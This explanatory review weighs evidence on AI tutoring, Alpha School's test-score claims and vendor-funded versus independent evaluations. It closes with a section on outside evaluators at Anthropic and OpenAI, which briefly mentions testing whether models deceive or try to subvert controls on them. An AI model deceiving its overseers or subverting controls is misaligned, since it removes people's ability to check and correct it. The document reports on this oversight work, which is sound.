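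Pupils of the lowest-rated third of tutors gained most: 65% passed with the tool and 56% without it. The gain was 7 percentage points for pupils of the least experienced tutors, and it shrank as tutors' ratings and experience rose. The added effect of an AI therefore depends on which staff use it. A company with weak tutors might gain more from this tool than the average suggests, and one that employs only experts might gain almost nothing. The AI in the Eedi trial may have added something even though the tutors were experts, but it drafted every message, whereas this tool relies on a button that experienced tutors can easily ignore.

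The tool also changed how tutors taught. Tutors who had it asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often. Such requests made up only about 3% of messages, so the increase was a fraction of a percentage point, not the 10 percentage points that Stanford SCALE reports.

The tool produced no significant gain on the district's end-of-year maths test. Wang and colleagues had registered that test as their main outcome, but switched to results from individual sessions because most pupils had little exposure to the tool. They calculate that a full year with it might add 0.024 SD, which would count as small on Kraft's scale. Even a small gain could be good value, since the tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, though that figure doesn't include the tutor's pay.

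### AI tutors without human tutors

In other trials, students have talked to an AI directly, with no tutor in between. These trials come closer to measuring the effect of AI alone, although a class teacher is often still in the room. Their results also depend heavily on whether students can use the AI during the test. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence about AI in schools. In these, students usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed when they later worked without it.

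The best-known example is the trial in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025). About a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with GPT-4 (a model from 2023) as an ordinary chatbot, with a version of GPT-4 that had guardrails, or with no AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Both kinds of AI improved students' work during practice, and the version with guardrails helped more. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised without AI did better than those who had used the ordinary chatbot and about the same as those who had used the version with guardrails.

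Both versions appeared to work in the practice sessions, but the ordinary chatbot reduced learning and the restricted tutor had an effect close to zero. Eedi's *Launched* cites the chatbot's harm as a reason for restricting its own AI tutor, but doesn't mention the result for the restricted tutor from the same trial.

Unrestricted access to an AI tutor doesn't always harm learning. In an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 334 university students studied for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor, based on GPT-4, raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read by themselves first. The experiment rewarded students for doing well in the exam, which may have given them more reason to learn from the AI than to copy its answers.

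Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared AI with teaching staff instead of with no help. In the study, 194 Harvard undergraduates in a physics course learned the same material either from an AI tutor or in a class built around activities. They learned significantly more in less time from the AI. The paper came out in mid-2025, so the model was no newer than that.

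This is like comparing the invented service's 54% with the AI only to its 60% with tutors only, except that at Harvard the AI did better. The result applies to an AI lesson that people had designed carefully around research on teaching, and to students who had chosen to take physics at a selective university. Liz Cohen of 50CAN, an education campaign group, suggests in The 74 that tutoring entirely by AI favours students who already want to do the work. Human tutors may add most for less motivated students, and a trial at Harvard includes few of them.

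*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a newer trial, from March 2026, with the factorial design that the invented table calls for. More than 6,000 pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used the same maths practice website with or without an AI tutor. The researchers separately varied whether pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Because both factors are features of the software, the trial can show how the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule work together, but not how the AI tutor and teachers do.

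With the AI, pupils completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a short test a week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those who had used the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the question from the first exercise if they had practised that topic, and no higher if they hadn't. The gain was only marginally significant, and it was the clearest of several results that Oreopoulos and colleagues examined, so it may be partly luck. Fasiang and Barshay report in *From the Field* that Oreopoulos said AI "has a little bit of benefit".

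In a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The trial covered 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the AI lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 (findings quoted in Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

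These students used the AI without a tutor, but every course had an instructor, so the trial measured the AI's added effect in an ordinary university course. That effect can be negative if students use the AI instead of doing the reading and exercises their instructors set, which is how the researchers interpret the fall in activity. Because there were only 30 instructors, some of the difference may reflect which instructors happened to be in each group. Final grades are also a less independent measure than an outside exam, especially if some instructors give marks for participation.

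### When the AI would do better without the tutor

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It could only use experiments that had also scored the AI by itself, so neither the Eedi trials nor the Tutor CoPilot trial would qualify. The combinations usually beat people working alone, which is the comparison that tutoring companies report. They did relatively badly when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something.

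An Eedi tutor decides whether the AI's draft is good enough and rewrites it if it isn't. The supervised AI could therefore beat a human tutor even if the supervising tutor makes its teaching worse. If a school pays tutors to check every message from a much better model than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the checks might improve safety but reduce learning, or they might improve both.

The newest evidence on AI tutoring without human tutors is unfavourable. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports a study in which AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. This doesn't contradict the first Eedi trial, in which a human tutor checked the AI's work. Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers behind Tutor CoPilot, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*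 that no solid research shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States.

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update of Fesler and colleagues' review, counts 52 causal papers, up from 20. Three more trials should follow in England in 2027. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, one will compare science revision with a guided AI, with a standard AI and without AI, then test pupils without AI one to two weeks later. The delayed test will help to separate learning from performance with the tool. None of the three trials, as the foundation describes them, compares an AI tutor working alone with the same AI under a human tutor's supervision.

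## School results without random assignment

Some of the boldest claims about AI in education come from schools that have run no trial. The best-known of these is Alpha School, an American private chain. It advertises that its pupils learn twice as much as their peers with two hours of academic work a day. Its pupils do get very high test scores, but their families chose the school and could pay for it. Besides the software, the pupils also have well-paid adults and a system of rewards to keep them working.

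### Software, guides and rewards

MacKenzie Price co-founded Alpha in Austin, Texas, and Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire, is its principal and main funder. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the chain now has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses. Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. In the mornings, pupils take lessons on a platform, now called TimeBack, that starts each of them at their own level. In the afternoons, they attend workshops on skills such as public speaking or running a business. Instead of teachers, Alpha employs "guides", who motivate pupils but don't plan lessons or mark homework. Guides earn at least $100,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*.

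The most detailed description comes from a parent who moved his family across the country so that his three children could attend Alpha's school for gifted pupils. His account, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), is largely favourable, but it differs from the advertising. The advertised two hours of work lasted from about 9 until noon or later. The school had one guide for every five pupils, and pupils who got stuck could book video calls with remote coaches, most of whom seemed to be in Brazil. The platform used no generative AI in 2024–25. It was closer to a checklist that sent pupils to ordinary educational programs, mainly IXL, which many American schools already use.

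The school also paid the children. A pupil who finished the day's lessons with at least 80% of the answers right earned about ten "GT bucks", worth 10 cents each, and could earn more by doing additional lessons. They spent the money on toys and snacks from a school catalogue.

### What a growth multiple measures

Alpha's figures come from MAP Growth, a test that millions of American pupils take up to three times a year. The test adjusts its difficulty to each pupil's answers, so one scale covers all grades. Alpha School's *Fall 2025 Academic Talk* (2025) puts its pupils' average growth at 2.6 times the norm, while Price, in *The Two-Hour School Day*, puts it at 2.3 times. Unbound Academy, a charter school that Price's group set up, claimed at least 2.9 times in its pitch to Arkansas officials.

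Alpha calculates a multiple by dividing a pupil's gain by the typical gain of pupils in the same grade with the same starting score. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, gives the example of a third grader in the middle of the national range for reading, who might gain 7 points between autumn and winter. If the pupil gains 14 points, Alpha counts that as 2x growth.

The method is unreliable for older pupils because their typical gains are close to zero. A strong ninth-grade reader typically gains 0.23 points from autumn to spring, so one who gains 2 points, which could be normal random variation, counts as growing about 9 times as fast as expected. An Alpha parent cited by Piper alleges that the school then averages the multiples of all its pupils. If so, averaging that ninth grader with a third grader who gained exactly the expected 7 points would give about 5x,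 even though the two pupils together gained 9 points, about 1.2 times the expected 7.23.

Percentiles avoid this problem. Future of Education's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In*, a post on Price's newsletter, reproduces analyses that Liemandt had two chatbots write about the results for autumn 2025 to winter 2026. The analyses cover about 407 maths growth records. In fourth-grade maths, the weakest result, the typical Alpha pupil made more progress than 65% of pupils nationally with the same starting score. That is a good result, though it sounds much less dramatic than a multiple. In several other grades the figure was well above 90%.

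Many pupils can also miss a goal that the average meets. Internal data that *The New York Times* obtained and Arshad summarises show that 42% of Alpha's pupils met the goal of 2x growth in both maths and reading. About half of those in kindergarten to grade 8 missed it in maths. Some pupils in any school gain twice the typical amount, so the 42% would be easier to interpret alongside the share who do so in comparable schools.

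### The case for Alpha

The strongest argument for Alpha is that its figures measure growth, so they can't be high merely because clever children go there. A parent makes this point in a comment on Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a post by a public school teacher. The parent's daughter scored 213 in maths in the autumn, at the 97th percentile, and 230 by winter. Pupils who start at 213 typically reach 220. The parent argues that selection could explain her high starting score, but not why she then gained more than twice as much as other children with the same score.

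Some experts are also impressed by Alpha School. Kelly Miller, a co-author of the Harvard trial of an AI physics tutor, told a reporter that Alpha's approach is "better than what currently exists in K–12" (Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*). But she also asked what the point was without a relationship between teachers and students, and wanted a more rigorous analysis of why the model works. Wexler reports in *The Alpha School Debate* that Carl Hendrick, a prominent writer on the science of learning, was a sceptic until he visited. Another specialist, Zach Groshell, called Alpha's approach "cognitive load theory in a bottle". Both men now work with Alpha on its teaching software, so their praise is not independent.

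Even some critics accept that the pupils are learning quickly. Piper thinks the gains are probably real for children whom the program suits, though nowhere near double, and the teacher behind Five Twelve Thirteen agrees that the pupils learn faster than typical public school pupils. These views are reasons to take the results seriously, but it is harder to work out what caused them.

### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

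Selection effects are differences in results that come from who is in a group rather than from what happens to them there. At Alpha, they can arise at several points, starting with which families apply. Parents must have money, be willing to try an unusual school, and put effort into getting there. The parent who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review flew to Austin five times in eight weeks before moving.

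Alpha then decides whom to admit. Meyer pieced together its criteria from application forms and interviews in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* Applicants spend at least part of a day at the school. They must be "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence" and must not have been suspended or expelled from a previous school for bad behaviour. Price also looks for children who are "coachable" and want to attend. She has said on a podcast that if a reluctant child asks her to, she will turn them down without telling the parents why.

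Accounts differ on how many applicants this excludes. An analysis in Austin Scholar's *The science behind Alpha’s amazing results* describes the Austin school's pupils as admitted "without selective admission", and the Astral Codex Ten reviewer found that Alpha had spare places and accepted nearly everyone who applied. Even if both are right, the pupils could still be a highly selected group if only keen and well-supported children apply.

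That kind of selection can affect growth as well as starting scores. Two children who both score 213 in the autumn may have very different prospects if only one has parents who check every assignment, or if one came from a school that held pupils back. The reviewer's children came from a selective private school that refused to let pupils work ahead of their grade. A bright child who leaves such a school may advance quickly in any program that permits it, and anyone who compares that child with pupils who had the same starting score will credit the new school with all of the difference. Comparing each child's growth at Alpha with their own growth before they joined would be better, as Five Twelve Thirteen suggests, but it would still not separate the effect of the software from the effect of being free to move ahead.

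Departures can also inflate a school's results. A pupil needs two scores to have a growth record, so one who leaves between the autumn and winter tests drops out of the average. Suppose 100 pupils start at a school where the typical gain is 7 points. Eighty of them gain 14 points and take the winter test, while the other 20 struggle, gain 2 points and leave before it. The school will report 2x growth, but the average for everyone who started is 11.6 points, or about 1.7x. The Texas Tribune, in an investigation with ProPublica, cites reports of families who left Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas, after their children fell behind or became anxious. Alpha disputes those reports, and it hasn't released data on how many pupils left or how they were doing.

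The last step is choosing which pupils to report on. Brownsville matters to Alpha's argument because the city is poor and tuition there is only $10,000. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that pupils across the grades there had gone from 30% to 80% mastery. But Jennifer Steele, an education professor who reviewed Alpha's published report for the Tribune, found that it showed this improvement only for second graders.

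In the internal data, only about a fifth of Alpha's private school pupils scored at or below the national median in maths in autumn 2025, and 37% of that group met the 2x goal by winter. The share of weaker pupils is low partly because of what the others had already learned at Alpha, so it overstates how selective the school is. Still, the averages come from a group in which few children were behind.

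### Guides, rewards and the five percent problem

If selection fully explained Alpha's results, its pupils would have done just as well elsewhere. Alpha may instead make them learn faster, but mainly through its guides and rewards. The distinction matters to a school thinking of buying TimeBack, because the school can hire guides and pay its pupils but can't choose which families they come from.

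Alpha's own principal, Liemandt, favours the second explanation. Alpha School quotes him as saying that the model works because it is "Ten percent technology. Ninety percent motivation." The reviewer's children tried the technology without the school for three and a half months before they enrolled. Their father asked them to do about an hour of IXL a day, and "it was a fight every time". Once they enrolled, the same lessons became a game, and they asked to do more of them at the park to earn GT bucks.

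Alpha also tried its platform with home-schooling families. The Astral Codex Ten review reports that these children used it for about two hours a day, as planned, but learned at about the normal rate, compared with 2.6 times that rate on Alpha's campuses. Since the hours were similar, the guides and rewards may have improved pupils' concentration as well as their time at the screen. The randomised trial of supervisors in Uttar Pradesh found something similar. But home-schooling families differ from families who pay $40,000, so selection may explain part of the gap. Normal growth on two hours a day is also a respectable result if the parents weren't teaching the same subjects.

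The evidence about guides without the platform is weaker. In its early years, Alpha had small groups and adults who led short bursts of work, but not the platform. The head of its high school told the reviewer that pupils from that period were academically "fine", and that later cohorts arrived stronger after the school adopted the platform. Taken at face value, the platform alone and the adults alone each produced ordinary results, and only the combination did much better. That would be a large positive interaction, and dividing the credit 90 to 10 would make little sense. However, the account of the early years is one person's recollection, and the school grew and changed in other ways over the same period.

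The type of software seems to have made less difference. In 2025 Alpha replaced most of the old platform and brought in generative AI, in a project that it says cost more than $100 million. Five Twelve Thirteen averaged the published multiples and got about 2.5 for maths and 2.8 for reading, almost the same as the previous year's 2.6. The parent who defended Alpha in the comments replied that TimeBack was new and full of bugs, and that pupils already near the top are harder to speed up. The averages also aren't weighted by the number of pupils in each grade. Even so, they show no sign that generative AI added much to what guides, rewards and IXL had already achieved. The same teacher, who works in a public school in Colorado and mostly teaches whole classes, had just recorded growth of 1.5 times the norm.

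Rewards that depend on a test score can raise it by making pupils try harder on the test, even if they haven't learned more. Wexler reports that one Alpha pupil's guide promised her an online shopping cart full of pink merchandise if she reached the 90th percentile in science, and eight weeks later she reached the 95th. She may have learned a lot of science, but most of the pupils behind the national norms had no such prize, so some of the difference between her score and theirs may come from extra effort.

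Makers of ordinary educational software face a similar difficulty. Holt calls it the five percent problem, because estimates such as Khan Academy's cover only the small share of pupils who used the program as recommended. Holt also lists estimates of 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 SD for i-Ready and 0.14 SD for IXL, and says that similarly few pupils used those programs as much as recommended. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of another program, Zearn, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas. Pupils who were more confident that they could improve also used Zearn more, but their confidence could be a cause or a result of that use.

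Alpha's figures are better than these in one respect, because they include everyone who took both tests, not only the heaviest users. But the school attracts families whose children would be heavy users anywhere, so the selection happens at enrolment rather than in the analysis. It also pays adults to make sure the children use the software heavily. A district that gave IXL or TimeBack to all its pupils would also have the 95% who are not heavy users.

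### Unbound Academy

Unbound Academy opened in Arizona in autumn 2025 as a free public charter school, with Price as president of its board. According to its enrolment page, it teaches grades 4 to 8 online and accepts all eligible applicants. In its application it promised to bring Alpha's methods to ordinary public school pupils. Its long-term target was for at least 90% of them to be proficient on the state tests, and it aimed to get about halfway there in the first year, citing the results of its affiliated schools. Meyer found the first year's results in a slideshow for the school's board:

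| Share of pupils proficient | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level assumed in the application | 34% | 40% |
| First-year target | 60% | 65% |
| First-year result | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

Meyer works for Amplify, a curriculum company, though he writes that the post gives only his own views. His employer is a reason to read his interpretation with some care, but the numbers come from the school, and The Texas Tribune reports the same results and targets. Both accounts rely on preliminary scores. The state education department refused to give the Tribune the underlying data and released its official spring results only in November, according to *Arizona schools see small academic growth in spring 2026 assessment results* (Dao and Archer, 2026).

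The results show that Unbound's forecast was badly wrong, but not that its pupils learned little. The 34% and 40% were assumptions about the pupils it would attract, not measurements of the pupils who enrolled. If only 5% of them were proficient in maths when they arrived, 10% would be an improvement. Proficiency is also judged against a pass mark, so a pupil who started three grades behind and caught up by two would still count as not proficient.

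The comparison with Alpha also cannot isolate the effect of admission, although Meyer hoped it might. Unbound was in its first year, taught online, and planned for one guide for every 20 pupils rather than one for every five. Any of these differences could have lowered its results even if it had enrolled the same children as Alpha. Meyer concludes that producing successful pupils is far harder than selecting them, but the scores are equally consistent with the software needing a guide in the room.

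Texas Preparatory School in Austin, a second charter school that used Alpha's program, has earlier results for comparison. During the partnership, an Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of the school's pupils were now passing the state exams. The Texas Tribune found that, in the official results, the share who reached the lowest passing level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at their grade level fell from 10% to zero. The school was already failing before Alpha arrived, and the state's order to close it during the partnership may have hurt its results. But these figures don't support the claim that Alpha's program rapidly transforms the results of ordinary pupils.

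### Data that would settle the question

Alpha could answer many of these doubts with records it probably has. The most useful would be a list of every pupil enrolled each autumn, with starting scores, later scores and the date anyone left. Outside researchers could then follow the leavers into their next schools and count them in the results. Scores from the years before pupils joined would show whether they were already improving faster than others with the same scores. *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* (Krudy and Miller, 2026) quotes Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, as noting that Alpha's comparisons adjust only for scores at the start of the autumn term. For Unbound, autumn and spring scores on the same test would show more than the share of pupils who were proficient.

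An admission lottery would be better still. If more families applied than a campus could take, Alpha could draw names at random and compare the winners with the losers, whose parents had wanted the school just as much. Alpha would have to test both groups under the same conditions, without prizes for high scores. A campus with empty places can't hold an admission lottery, but Alpha could hold one for scholarships at its expensive campuses.

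Even a lottery would measure only the combined effect of guides, rewards, workshops and software. The public school pilots offer a chance to separate them. Arshad reports that more than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform, in schools that can't remove struggling pupils and don't offer Alpha's prizes. Houston's superintendent says that pupils at its two pilot schools spent more time on the apps than planned, which left less time for other activities. If districts chose at random which classes got the platform, and which of those also got guides, they could measure how much the platform and the guides each contribute among pupils who had not sought out the program.

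## Comparisons of vendor-funded and independent evaluations

Alpha School analyses its own test scores and chooses which to publish. Other companies run trials of their products or pay researchers to do so. These trials can be large and randomised, but vendor-funded evaluations (those a product's maker runs, commissions or pays for) still tend to report larger benefits than independent ones. Education researchers call this gap the developer effect. Part of it probably arises because companies leave disappointing results unpublished. Another part may be a real benefit from the extra help that a vendor's staff give during a trial.

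### The size of the gap

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence. It compared evaluations of the same program and found that effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had conducted or funded the study.

The data for the analysis came from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education launched in 2002 to help schools choose products. Vendors have a financial reason to produce favourable studies, because some struggling schools can get federal improvement funds only if they choose programs with rigorous evidence of a benefit. The Hechinger Report describes a 2019 draft of the analysis, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programs, some from as far back as 1984. Wolf counted a study as a developer study if the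 program's inventors, its distributors or their employees took part in the research, or if the developer paid an outside researcher to do it. Published reports didn't always disclose who had paid, so she often had to contact the researchers to find out.

A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead. If developers mostly tested one-to-one tutoring and independent researchers mostly tested whole-class curricula, the developers' studies would show larger effects even if everyone was equally careful. Wolf's team therefore adjusted for features such as the type of program, the pupils' age and the size of the study. In the draft, developer studies still found benefits about 1.7 times as large on average. For the 18 programs that had studies of both kinds, the benefits were about 1.8 times as large, slightly above the published figure of 1.7.

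Comparing studies of the same program addresses the objection that developers might pay for studies of better programs. But the comparison covers only 18 programs, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower than 1.7. A program can also change between studies.

An earlier analysis, from 2016 and mentioned by The Hechinger Report, also found a developer effect in a smaller group of maths programs, but these came from the same government collection, so it isn't fully separate confirmation. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies and found that effects were roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, in small trials as in large ones, and on experimenter-made tests as on independent ones. A vendor that pays for a study can often influence all three features.

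### Choosing results, pupils and schools

Governments and foundations usually fund independent researchers and expect a report even if the program failed, but a company can keep a disappointing report to itself. Wolf suspects that companies tend to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away", and her team found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings more often than independent researchers do.

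This kind of selection can produce a large developer effect even if every individual trial is sound. Suppose a program really raises scores by 0.10 SD, the median in Kraft's collection of education trials, and a company tests it many times with 200 pupils in each group. The results will vary by chance around 0.10 SD, with a standard error of about 0.10 SD. If the company publishes only the better half, the published average will be about 0.18 SD. With 2,000 pupils in each group, it would be only about 0.13 SD, because the results of large trials vary less.

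Unpublished trials are difficult to count, but researchers can look for traces of them. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) pooled 82 randomised trials of text messages, calls and apps for parents, and searched trial registries, funders' records and other sources for trials that nobody had written up. They used these to estimate how the chance of a write-up depends on whether the result is statistically significant. The same method would work for AI tutors only if vendors left a record of each trial, for example by registering it before it began. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness has run a registry for this purpose since 2018.

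Companies can also report a trial's outcomes selectively. If a program has no effect and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. A report that includes only that outcome will look like good evidence. Developers may also use their own narrow tests.

Leaving out pupils can also inflate a program's measured effect. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, told a conference about a study that dropped struggling pupils from the program group if they didn't finish the program, but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. If two groups of 100 pupils both average 50 marks, with an SD of 15, removing ten pupils who average 35 from the program group raises its average to 51.7. A program that did nothing would then appear to produce a gain of 0.11 SD. Wolf found differences of this sort when she compared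 developer and independent studies. One developer study, for example, excluded some pupils after they had been randomly assigned to the program.

A vendor can also recruit favourable schools, with working computers and a head teacher who asked for the product. Random assignment within those schools gives a sound estimate for them, but other schools may see less benefit. Finally, the vendor's staff may train teachers, fix technical problems and chase absent pupils more energetically than they would for an ordinary customer. Wolf and colleagues' summary offers no evidence on favourable schools or additional support. Testing either explanation would require each study to report in detail how it recruited schools and who helped them.

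### When the vendor's help is part of the result

Extra support differs from the other explanations because the pupils really do learn more. Suppose the company behind the invented maths service runs its own trial with experienced tutors who each look after 20 pupils. The pass rate is 70%, against 50% with ordinary lessons, so the package effect is 20 percentage points. The company then signs up hundreds of schools and gives them newly trained tutors with 100 pupils each. An independent trial in those schools finds a pass rate of 62%, a gain of 12 points. The developer's result is 1.7 times the independent one (20/12), although nobody hid results or dropped pupils.

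Each trial accurately measured the service it tested. Preregistering the first trial or using an independent test would not have brought its result closer to the second trial's. To reproduce the first trial's result, schools would have needed to know how many tutors the company had provided and to require the same number in their contracts.

The model was the same in both trials, so the fall in the gain from 20 points to 12 doesn't show that the company exaggerated what its model could do. Dividing every vendor's figure by 1.7 would also be unsafe. Here that gives 12 points, which is too low for a school that gets the original staffing. It is three times too high for a school that plans to use the AI without tutors, because the AI alone raised the pass rate by only 4 points.

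A buyer of a hybrid system can't use Wolf's ratio to judge how much of a vendor's result to believe. If the ratio mostly reflects unpublished failures, the benefit was smaller than the published figures suggest. It may instead mostly reflect additional support, in which case the benefit was real but later customers may have to pay for that support separately. Publishing every trial along with its staffing would help to distinguish these explanations.

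### Reasons to keep vendor-funded trials

Developers may get better results because they know how to run their own programs. A company that has watched hundreds of teachers use its software knows which mistakes they make in the first week. An independent team may repeat those mistakes, so its study could underestimate what a competent school would achieve. This is a good reason to let the developer train the schools, but not to let it decide which results to publish.

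It is also reasonable to use an early trial to test whether a product can work at all. If pupils gain nothing when the vendor's best staff run the program, there is little point in testing it under ordinary conditions. But it is a problem when a company advertises the early result as what a typical school should expect.

The most practical argument for vendor funding is that many products would otherwise have no trial, because few others will pay for one. The US Institute of Education Sciences has supported more than 350 experiments since 2002, and the Education Endowment Foundation in England has commissioned more than 150 since 2010, but companies release new AI products far faster than either could test them. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of the institute's contracts, which is likely to reduce the number of independent American trials over the next few years.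 Developers, including Google, have also helped to run some of the most informative AI trials.

An average across studies is also a poor guide to any particular one. A ratio of 1.7 could arise if every developer study's result were 70% too high, or if half were accurate and the other half were 140% too high. Google's trial in Sierra Leone used an outside organisation's test and kept more than 90% of its pupils to the end, so dividing its result by 1.7 would correct for faults it may not have.

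Effect sizes are also hard to compare because they depend on the test and on how much the pupils' scores vary. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, examines 197 studies of early reading programs in low- and middle-income countries. Reading one more word per minute corresponded to 0.03 SD in some studies and 0.55 SD in others. If developers tend to choose tests or pupils that produce a larger effect size for the same gain, some of the developer effect isn't a difference in learning. The paper recommends that evaluators also report raw gains, such as words per minute.

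### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of advanced AI also evaluate their own products, but in their case the concern is that they will understate dangers rather than exaggerate benefits. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The terms of those agreements determine how much of the selection that worries education researchers is still possible.

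Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people with company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

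OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms.

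| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and tests |
| Pay | None for METR's first assessment, apart from free use of AI models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Explaining redactions | METR can reveal that they happened and whether its findings depended on them | Both can explain how they affected the conclusions |
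| Other limits on publication | No veto | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff told it |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

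These terms make it much harder to suppress a bad result. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The largest gap concerns OpenAI's internal models. If Transluce finds deception in a model that OpenAI has not released, Transluce's public report won't include it, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. This is a serious limitation because a company's most capable models may be ones it has not released.

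The terms do less to prevent a company from choosing what the evaluators examine. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and it approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can publish a list of refused requests, so readers can at least see what access was withheld. METR has more freedom in its OpenAI project because it can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access the two organisations have agreed.

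Evaluators can avoid being paid by AI companies more easily than they can avoid depending on them for access. By Wolf's definition, an evaluation that a company commissions from an outside firm is a developer study. This would include Accenture's work for Anthropic, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic is paying for that work but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict by taking no fee, but they still need the companies' permission to continue. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent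 reviews* (2026), both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish before the terms became public. The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets.

None of this deals with help from the company's staff. If engineers quickly stop a misbehaving model while evaluators are present, the record of harm will reflect the engineers' work as well as the model's behaviour. Transluce plans to document the conditions under which it worked, and it would be useful to include what staff did during the tests.

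METR's first reports from Anthropic show that outside evaluators with access can make comparisons that readers of the public report alone could not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

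Readers still can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

One of METR's conclusions raises the same problem as the tutoring trials. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers and its AI work on the same projects, so the AI's share may depend on whether it is measured by what the AI could do without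 the researchers or by what the researchers would lose without the AI. Outsiders would need the underlying records to tell which measure the 80% is closer to.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about AI risk should be public because there are no settled methods for judging whether an AI system might escape human control. Education researchers, by contrast, agree on how to score a maths test and compare two groups of pupils. A reader who trusts METR's independence may still disagree with how it weighed the evidence, but can't tell whether that disagreement matters when most of the evidence isn't public.

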